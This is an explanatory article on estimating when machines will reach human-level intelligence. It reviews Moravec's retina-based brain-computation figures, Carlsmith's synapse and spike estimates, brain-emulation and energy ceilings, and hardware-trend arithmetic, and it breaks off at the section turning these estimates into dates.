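# Estimating when machines will reach human-level intelligence from hardware trends and evolution

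## What is being estimated, and the terms needed to follow it

A forecast of human-level machine intelligence is an estimate of when machines will be able to think as well as people do. Some forecasters poll experts, and others extrapolate from the recent record of AI programs. Two other approaches start from biology to estimate how much computation intelligence requires and when people will be able to afford it.

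One of them compares computers with brains. It estimates how fast a computer would have to run to do the work of a human brain, then uses the falling price of computing to predict the year in which a computer that fast will be cheap enough to use. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most to develop it. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) traces the idea to the early 1970s, when he was programming a mainframe to see in stereo and found it far too slow to do so in real time. He reasoned that doing the work of a whole nervous system would take much more computing power, and he tried to work out how much more.

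The other line of argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, probably before long. Moravec also made this argument, and compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible well before anyone built an aircraft. To yield a date, the argument also needs an estimate of the computing required to rerun the relevant part of evolution on a machine. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the argument critically in a 2012 paper.

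### The target

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, count a machine as human-level if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They included "or exceeds" because they thought a machine exactly at human level in every domain was unlikely, except perhaps as a close copy of a particular brain. Software was already far better than people in many fields, such as arithmetic, where a pocket calculator beats everyone. So a machine that has just caught up with people in its weakest domain will be well past them in others.

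Writers in this field have considered several related kinds of machine intelligence, some much harder to achieve than others. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Moravec had robots in mind, so he included seeing and moving about as well as reasoning. More recent authors mostly write about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but define it differently. In the Google DeepMind document *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults across many kinds of non-physical work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require AGI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

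The wording of the question can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two sound nearly the same, but the second also requires somebody to deploy the machines.

### Units of computing

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching one from memory. The original Macintosh of 1984 ran at half a MIPS, or 500,000 instructions per second. A job of 100 million instructions would have taken it 200 seconds, while a 100-MIPS machine does the same job in one second.

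Later writers mostly count FLOP. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as 3.1 times 0.27. FLOP measures a total amount of arithmetic, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, like miles and miles per hour. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write the speed as "FLOPS". Shulman and Bostrom, who do this, put a very simple computer model of one nerve cell at about 1,000 FLOP/s. Running that model for a minute of simulated time therefore takes 60,000 FLOP in total, however fast the computer is.

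A slower computer can complete the same total amount of computation if it runs for longer. The Japanese K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, so a job of 10^21 FLOP would have taken it 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A machine with a tenth of the speed could do the same job in eleven and a half days. But a robot that must catch a ball needs a minimum speed, because it has to finish computing before the ball arrives. The brain comparison estimates a speed. Evolution's computing is naturally measured as a total, and converting it to a speed requires choosing how long the rerun may take. Shulman and Bostrom allow one year.

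MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion rate. On an old processor with no circuitry for decimals, one FLOP could take dozens of instructions, while on a modern chip one instruction can perform many FLOP. People who compare the two tend to count both instructions and FLOP as "operations". Moravec does this in his 2004 account, treating 1 MIPS as 10^6 operations per second.

This looseness matters less than one might expect because the estimates deal in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1,000 and 1,000,000 are three orders of magnitude apart. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the largest supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude more than the first Macintosh, and a 30% error in either number would barely change the gap.

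The growth that closes such gaps is usually called Moore's law. Strictly, Moore's law concerns the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that manufacturers fit on a chip, which has grown exponentially for decades. People also use the name loosely for growth in computing per dollar, and sometimes for growth in processor speed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses it for processor speed, with a doubling every eighteen months. Moravec's chart shows computing per dollar, measured as the MIPS that $1,000 would buy in each year since 1900. The loose usage caught on because the three quantities rose together for a long time, but they can grow at different rates.

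Some authors quote a doubling time and others the time for a factor of ten. Ten is about 3.3 doublings (2 multiplied by itself 3.3 times), so the conversion is quick:

- doubling every 12 months gives a factor of ten in 3.3 years, and roughly a thousandfold in ten years
- doubling every 18 months gives a factor of ten in 5 years
- doubling every two years gives a factor of ten in 6.6 years

Shulman and Bostrom give 6.7 years per order of magnitude for ordinary computers before 2012, a doubling time of almost exactly two years.

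### Training and running

Training is the one-time computation that produces a model, a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Running is the computation needed each time the finished model is used. If training takes 10^21 FLOP and answering one question takes 10^12, then answering a billion questions takes as much computation as training.

Moravec described this split in 1998 and called it "decoupling training from use". Speech recognition programs at the time took months or years to train, but customers received copies that were already trained. He expected robots to work the same way. A big computer at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would do the learning, and the makers would copy the result into many robots with modest processors. At that ratio, one day of computing at the factory equals nearly three years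 on the robot's own hardware.

Animals can't do this, so each one has to learn for itself, with the same brain it uses to get through the day. An estimate of how fast the brain computes is therefore closest to a running figure, the speed a machine needs to act and respond at a human pace. The total computing that made the brain able to do this, over a childhood or over the whole of evolution, is a separate and potentially far larger quantity.

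### The brain in a few numbers

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals, mostly on branches called dendrites, and sends its own along a fiber called the axon. Moravec uses a figure of 100 billion neurons for the human brain. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives 86 billion. The two figures are the same to the nearest order of magnitude.

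A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Moravec puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion, about a thousand for each neuron. Learning changes how strongly a synapse transmits, and he assumes synapses hold most of the brain's memory.

The signal that travels down the axon is a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A neuron fires a spike when the combined effect of its inputs passes a threshold. Its spikes are all about the same size, so only their presence and timing matter. When a spike reaches a synapse, it normally triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Moravec puts a neuron's maximum rate at 1,000 finely timed spikes a second, but most neurons fire far less often most of the time.

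Converting these figures for neurons, synapses and spikes into operations per second requires a further assumption about how much of what the cells do counts as useful computation.

### The parts of a forecast

Every forecast of this kind contains a requirement, a trend and a premise.

The requirement is an amount of computing. For Moravec, this is brain-equivalent computing, the speed a computer would need to do the brain's work with efficient programs, and he puts it at about 100 million MIPS. Efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, using whatever method needs the least computing, rather than simulate the brain cell by cell.

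The trend says how fast affordable computing grows. It needs a budget to go with it, since a government can buy a given speed many years before a household can. With both in hand, the date is a matter of arithmetic. If $R$ is the requirement, $C$ is what the budget buys today, and $T$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = T \cdot \log_2 (R / C)$$

Suppose a task needs a million MIPS and the budget now buys a thousand. Closing that thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years if each doubling takes eighteen months. If the task turns out to need ten million MIPS, the wait is about twenty years. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of the requirement, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the estimate by only about five years, whatever the requirement's size, as long as the trend holds.

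This gives a date for when enough computing will be affordable. To predict when machines will be intelligent, the forecaster must also assume that machines with human abilities will follow soon after. Moravec states his version of this assumption at the start of *Power and Presence*, a chapter from his 1998 book, where he writes that how soon intelligent machines come depends on how fast computing power grows. Bostrom's paper of the same year is more guarded. The calculation he describes estimates when computers will have the "raw power" to match a human intellect, which covers only the first two parts.

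The outline of a much earlier article by Moravec, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), has the same structure. He first derives, in two different ways, a millionfold gap between the computers of the time and intelligent nervous systems. He then examines the development of electronics and concludes that the gap could close in ten years. After that, he turns to the hardware and software that would use the new power to reach human equivalence, perhaps by the next decade.

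An evolutionary forecast can use the same hardware trend, but with a different requirement and premise. The requirement is the computing needed to repeat what natural selection did. The premise is that a search on that scale would find intelligence again.

Recent forecasters still use much of this approach. Sarma and colleagues describe a family of "compute-centric" models ("compute" means computing resources), which project from trends in processing power, hardware spending and the computation used in training. A weaker version of Moravec's premise also appears in safety planning. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. This assumption links capability to computing but does not specify how much computing corresponds to a human.

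### An early example: Good's projection

Good, a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, was estimating when thinking machines would arrive before Moravec did. Muehlhauser collected his successive estimates. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) tied his guess to the size of the brain. He named 1978 as the year and $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars as the cost, which is about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He explained that the cost was so high because the human cerebral cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites. But he added that he might have overestimated, because future electronic components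 would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. If speed could fully make up for numbers, 10,000 such components would do the work of the 10 billion neurons. Good did not make this calculation, nor did he convert the neurons into a computing speed.

By 1965 Good was saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. His better-known projection is in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and uses the history of the earlier ones to predict the rest. Muehlhauser quotes the resulting date for the ultraintelligent machine as "c. 1994 ± 10"; other accounts give 1993. Either way, the window ran from the early 1980s to the early 2000s.

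Good said he raised the matter so early because, even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be enormous, good or bad. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980 (quoted in Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

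## How much computing the human brain does

Moravec reached his figure of 100 million MIPS in stages. In 1976 he worked from how fast neurons switch and how slowly a computer of the time processed pictures. In the 1980s he based his estimate on the retina instead, and in 1998 he changed how he scaled the retina up to a whole brain. Other researchers have counted synapses, estimated the computing needed to model nerve cells, or worked from how much energy the brain has available. Their estimates range from about 10^12 operations per second to 10^43, mainly because they disagree about what a computer would have to reproduce. Doing what a brain does may take far less computing than tracking every cell or molecule in it.

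### Switching speed and picture processing

To compare a brain with a computer, Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, needed a measure that applies to both. He chose unpredictability. A rock does very little computing, on this view, because anyone can predict its next state, while a working computer might go on to any of an enormous number of states. If a system has N equally likely next states and takes t seconds to reach one, its "compute power" in bits per second is

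$$CP = \frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

He assumed that the human brain has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not firing, and that each can change once a millisecond. The number of possible next states is then 2 to the power of 40 billion. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion bits, and at a thousand steps a second, the total is 40 trillion bits per second.

Moravec's computer was the PDP-10, a mainframe common in AI laboratories. In one microsecond it could perform one of 32 instructions, using one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations. That choice is worth 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, or 27 million bits per second. But instructions often give the same result in any order, so he subtracted the bits that only record the order, which left 8.5 million. He rounded this up to 10 million to allow for a disk. Dividing the brain's 40 trillion by 10 million gives four million.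 Moravec wrote "about a million", but the difference is small for such a rough estimate.

The assumption about firing matters much more. Moravec treats every neuron as equally likely to fire or stay silent in every millisecond, but real neurons are silent nearly all the time. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. The general form of Moravec's formula allows for unequal odds, and at one spike per second it gives each neuron about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. The whole brain then comes to about 450 billion bits per second, or 45,000 PDP-10s. But unpredictability is a poor measure of computing, since a machine that only produced random bits very fast would score well, so this doesn't show that Moravec overrated the brain a hundredfold.

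The same essay also contains an estimate based on vision, which has held up better. The optic nerve has a million fibers, so Moravec treated each image as having a million points. He judged the visual cortex (the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight) to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges. At ten images a second, the visual system would perform 10,000 such operations per second. A hand-optimized program on the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to perform one on a picture of 256 by 256 points, so a million points would have taken 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow to match the visual system by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

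Moravec then divided this by ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. He had no measurement to support the factor of ten. He thought the same work in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, would take 10 to 100 times as many machines. The count covered only the visual system. Looking back in 2004, Moravec gave his 1970s figure for the brain as about 10^12 operations per second, which is what a million one-MIPS machines can do.

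### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is better suited to the comparison because biologists know a good deal about what it does. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes its wiring. Light-sensitive cells feed horizontal cells, which spread widely, and bipolar cells, which are narrower. Amacrine cells connect these, and about a million ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one patch of the image and signals whether brightness there differs from place to place, which indicates an edge, or from moment to moment, which indicates motion. Programmers had written code for robots to detect edges and motion, so Moravec could estimate how many computer instructions those tasks require.

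The 1998 calculation goes as follows:

- an image has a million points, and each needs one edge or motion detection
- a robot vision program uses about 100 instructions per detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions
- the retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

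The figure of 100 instructions fits Moravec's earlier experience. The 1976 program took 10 seconds, at about a million instructions per second, to process 65,536 points, or roughly 150 instructions per point. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) raised the figure to "a few hundred" instructions per detection, which would imply several thousand MIPS for the retina, but he kept the retina's total at "over 1,000" MIPS. He also called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

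The size ratio of 100,000 is the least certain number in the estimate. In the 1988 version, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the whole brain. (Carlsmith's review lists the 1988 result as 10^14, but Moravec's history dates the higher figure to the 1990s.) He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom on brain emulation, objected that the two tissues differ too much for a comparison of their volumes to be meaningful, and preferred to count neurons. According to Carlsmith, Moravec replied that counting neurons is misleading because a brain can shrink them without changing the total energy and materials it uses.

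Neither method gives one clear ratio between the brain and the retina. An estimate of 10^13 from neurons requires the brain to have 10,000 times as many as the retina. If the brain has 100 billion, the retina has 10 million, which is only plausible if the count leaves out the light-sensitive cells. Using Moravec's own 1998 figure of 100 million retinal neurons, the ratio drops to 1,000 and the estimate for the brain to 10^12. The volume ratio is also uncertain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimeters and a thickness of 0.16 millimeters. Its volume is then 0.4 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large. Scaling by that ratio gives 4 × 10^12, less than Moravec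 got from neurons in 1988.

Carlsmith worked out what happens to the retina's billion operations per second under each way of scaling:

| Scaled by | Brain divided by retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 |

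Moravec's second retina estimate is ten times his first, a difference well within the error of either. His final figure for the brain is the highest that scaling by volume or mass can justify. Scaling by neuron count or energy use gives at most a tenth of that figure, while scaling by synapse count gives at least that much.

### The Deep Blue and memory checks

Moravec offered two checks that don't use the retina. One used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to match the speed of Deep Blue's specialized chess chips, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two about equally powerful at chess, as their close match suggested.

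But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so almost any estimate of the brain's computing power could pass this test. Moravec's 1988 estimate of 10 million MIPS would require an efficiency of about 1/3, and an estimate of 10^17 operations per second would require about 1/33,000. Moravec added that "hardly anyone else" could manage 1/30, so the same check on an ordinary player would give a different answer.

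Deep Blue suggests only that the brain does at least 3 million MIPS, and even this assumes that Kasparov and the machine got equally good chess out of each operation. Their methods were very different. Chess computers had improved largely by examining about ten million times as many sequences of moves as the early programs did, which no person can do. Carlsmith gives a simpler example of how such comparisons can mislead. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. The brain didn't evolve for arithmetic or board games, so the computing a machine needs for them is little evidence of the brain's capacity.

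The memory check is better because it could have failed. Moravec supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Throughout the history of computing, machines had roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS. At that ratio, the brain should have 100 million MIPS, the same figure he got from the retina.

The exact match is partly luck. Moravec introduced the figure of one byte per synapse with the words "lets say", and the estimates that Carlsmith collects run from a quarter of a bit per synapse to about 5 bits, with some evidence for more. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15. A quarter of a bit at each of 10^14 synapses makes about 3 million megabytes, and a byte at each of 10^15 makes a billion. At one MIPS per megabyte, the check is therefore consistent with anything from 3 million to a billion MIPS.

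Moravec's estimate also assumes that brains and computers need the same ratio of memory to speed. Computers keep to this ratio because customers buy whichever they lack, and because a machine that can run through its whole memory in about a second suits its users' pace. Moravec knew of exceptions, such as the controllers of high-performance aircraft, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and automatic data libraries, which have many megabytes per MIPS. Someone who thinks the brain is more like a library, with a huge memory that it consults slowly, would estimate a lower speed for it.

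### Is the retina a fair sample?

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. According to Carlsmith, it also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. It copes with light levels that vary over about nine orders of magnitude in a day, although its neurons can signal a range of only about two. A program that finds edges in a well-lit video image does none of this. It is less clear how much computing the extra work requires. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture the adjustment to light.

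Some recent models of the retina suggest that the brain could do far more computing than Moravec estimated. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict the spikes of ganglion cells in salamanders looking at natural scenes. It needed about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's spikes for one second. Most of that computation is shared by all the cells in a patch of retina, so Carlsmith estimates that a network covering 2,500 cells would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, fitted to primate cells, needs about 10^8 per cell, compared with 1,000 in Moravec's estimate. Scaling up the network figures gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina and 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

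Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, with good reason. The researchers weren't trying to find the smallest network that would work, so the amount of computation partly reflects how large a network they chose. Predicting each spike is also harder than supplying the information that the spikes carry. He compares the salamander network, which takes in a patch of 50 by 50 points, with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. At ten pictures a second, the classifier uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network, yet it processes larger color images and identifies the objects in them. Presumably it does something like edge detection along the way. The functions that Moravec left out seem unlikely to multiply his figure by 10,000 or more, though nobody has ruled this out.

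Scaling up from the retina also depends on whether the rest of the brain resembles it. The retina has to fit inside the eye and let light through. Its signals run mostly in one direction, while the cortex has denser connections and many more loops. The retina also probably changes less with experience, which seems the most serious difference, since a program for detecting edges includes nothing for learning. Moravec argued, however, that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

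The estimate depends directly on how efficient the robot programs are. If a better programmer could write one that detects an edge in 10 instructions, the estimate for the brain would drop to 10^13. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be about right. But those numbers are for general-purpose computers, which Moravec said may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task. The estimate is still useful for working out how much general-purpose computing would match the brain, but it could be ten or more times too high as a measure of what the neural tissue itself does.

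The visual cortex, which has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, provides a comparison too. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match the cortex's labeling of pictures, picks the right label within five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as well as a person. If the visual cortex did nothing except label pictures, scaling up from that figure would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If labeling took 1% of the cortex's processing, the result would be 10^13 to 10^14. The true share is unknown. In a study that Carlsmith cites, researchers recorded from 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys, and in nearly half of them the picture shown could explain less than 15% of the variation in firing. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar comparisons in 2019 using systems for images, speech and translation.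 In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, he concludes that machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common alternative to the retina method is to count the spikes that reach synapses, each of which a computer could represent with one or more operations. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the operations per spike gives the brain's speed in operations per second.

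In his 1998 essay on the time to superintelligence, which Carlsmith quotes, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had reached 10^16 from 10^15 synapses and 10 signals per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 2 × 10^16 in 1999 from 100 trillion connections and 200 calculations per second. All three used the same method with slightly different inputs, so their estimates don't independently confirm a high figure, and if the method is wrong, all three estimates are wrong.

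Their firing rates are almost certainly too high, because spikes use energy and the brain has a limited supply. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study in which the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Bostrom's 100 therefore cannot be the average. If we use 0.1 to 1 instead, his formula gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, and most of his disagreement with Moravec disappears.

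Carlsmith's own estimate starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. He then multiplies by the computation needed for each event. His low figure is one FLOP, since a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a certain amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. His high figure of 100 FLOP allows for the way the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, with some margin. The resulting range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

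A model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. The least demanding model Carlsmith considers applies a simple threshold every 10 milliseconds and needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The most demanding, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane every tenth of a millisecond and needs about a million FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the range is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range, since the changes it makes are mostly slow. He also expects hormone-like chemicals and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, to add little, because their signals are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. The agreement between the ranges isn't independent evidence, since by his own account he started from one FLOP per event and then checked what a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover.

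The estimate depends heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives. If the computer has to update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a spike arrives, it needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The other large uncertainty is what happens in the dendrites, a neuron's receiving branches. Simple models add up all the inputs at once, but real branches can combine signals before passing them on. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the branching shape limits how much computation this adds. In Carlsmith's illustration, adding 1,000 inputs and applying one threshold-like step takes 1,010 FLOP. Sorting the inputs into ten branches, each with its own step, takes 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so with these figures the total can rise at most about elevenfold. The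 argument is much weaker if the computer must update every branch at every moment, because the rarity of spikes then no longer reduces the computation needed.

In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large a neural network they needed to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running it takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the complexity seems to come from a specific mechanism that real neurons have. They also thought that a smaller network could probably imitate the full model. Moreover, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't be used as one, so the difficulty of predicting a system doesn't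 measure how much computing it does.

Applying the same method to a computer chip shows how far off it can be. The V100, a graphics chip used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. A biologist who didn't know how the chip worked and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting the parts of the brain could overestimate its computing in the same way, though nobody knows by how much. The estimate could also be too low if the parts that matter are smaller than a synapse.

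### Simulating the brain in detail

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take, at several levels of detail, to emulate a brain, meaning to copy a particular brain closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. Their lowest estimate was 10^15 FLOP/s, for tracking the combined activity of groups of neurons. Their highest was 10^43 FLOP/s, for tracking single molecules.

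AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, lists the three levels of detail for simulating the brain that participants in its workshop found most plausible. Simulating individual spiking neurons takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Calculating voltages in many small compartments of each neuron takes 10^22 FLOP/s, and adding the chemistry inside the compartments takes 10^25 FLOP/s. The lowest figure may be a mistake, since Carlsmith points out that 10^15 connections, at 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second, would take 10^19 FLOP/s. He also notes that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

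These figures and Moravec's are compatible because they answer different questions. Someone who copies a brain without understanding it has to keep any detail that might matter. Moravec's efficient programs only have to do the same job as the brain, so he allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. But programmers then need to know what each piece of tissue does, or have another way to find suitable programs.

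When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had validated any of these budgets on a complete nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### Ceilings from energy and communication

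Researchers can use physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing without knowing how the brain works. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. In 2016, Sandberg used a lower energy per bit and put the limit at 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second.

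This is a limit on how many bits the brain can erase, and converting it to FLOP/s assumes that a computer needs at most about one FLOP for each erased bit. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight but thinks its conclusion is probably right. The brain is probably well below the limit anyway. Moravec made a similar comparison in 1976 and found the brain only about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics allows. That figure has the same weakness as his bits-per-second measure, but it gives some idea of how far below the limit the brain could be.

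How fast the brain communicates might also indicate how much it computes. AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes messages between neurons at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS (traversed edges per second), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a network. In the small number of computers they looked at, each 10^12 FLOP/s of arithmetic came with about 1.7 × 10^9 TEPS. If brains had the same balance, they would do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But brains may well put more of their resources into communication than computers do, in which case this estimate is too high. Carlsmith reports the calculation but had not vetted it.

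### How much is probably enough

After weighing this evidence and consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

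Studying the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough without revealing the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge to study is an old one. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, no definite number of bricks is equivalent to it.

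The estimate also covers only arithmetic and assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough. These requirements can be harder to meet than the arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every step.

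Moravec's 10^14 is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure and well inside the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith estimates from synapses and spikes. It has held up well for a calculation based on at most half a gram of tissue and some robot software. The range spans four orders of magnitude, or about twenty years of progress if computing power doubles every eighteen months. The table lists the main estimates, in operations per second unless otherwise noted.

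| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976, switching | 4 × 10^13 bits per second | Greatest possible unpredictability of 40 billion on-off neurons |
| Moravec, 1976, vision | 100,000 to 1.6 million PDP-10s (about 10^11 to 10^12) | Simple image operations in the visual system alone |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Efficient programs for the retina's edge and motion detection, scaled by neurons |
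| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | The same programs, scaled by volume |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Signals through synapses, at 100 per second |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Emulation of spiking neurons, of voltages within cells, or of cell chemistry |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Message traffic between neurons, converted at the ratio found in computers |
| Sandberg, 2016 | 1.6 × 10^22 bit erasures per second | Physical ceiling set by the brain's energy supply |
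| Drexler, 2019 | 10^15 | AI systems compared with brain regions that do similar work |
| Retina networks, scaled by Carlsmith | 10^16 to 10^20 | Prediction of individual spikes in the retina |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled by Carlsmith | 2 × 10^21 | Imitation of a detailed model of every neuron |
| Carlsmith, synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 | Signaling and learning, at 1 to 100 FLOP per event |
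| Carlsmith, overall | 10^15 | Amount more likely than not to be enough for everything the brain does |

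## From falling hardware prices to a date

Once Moravec had a speed for the brain, he could ask when a computer that fast would be cheap enough to use. The answer is the starting year plus the wait:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + T \cdot \log_2 (R / C)$$

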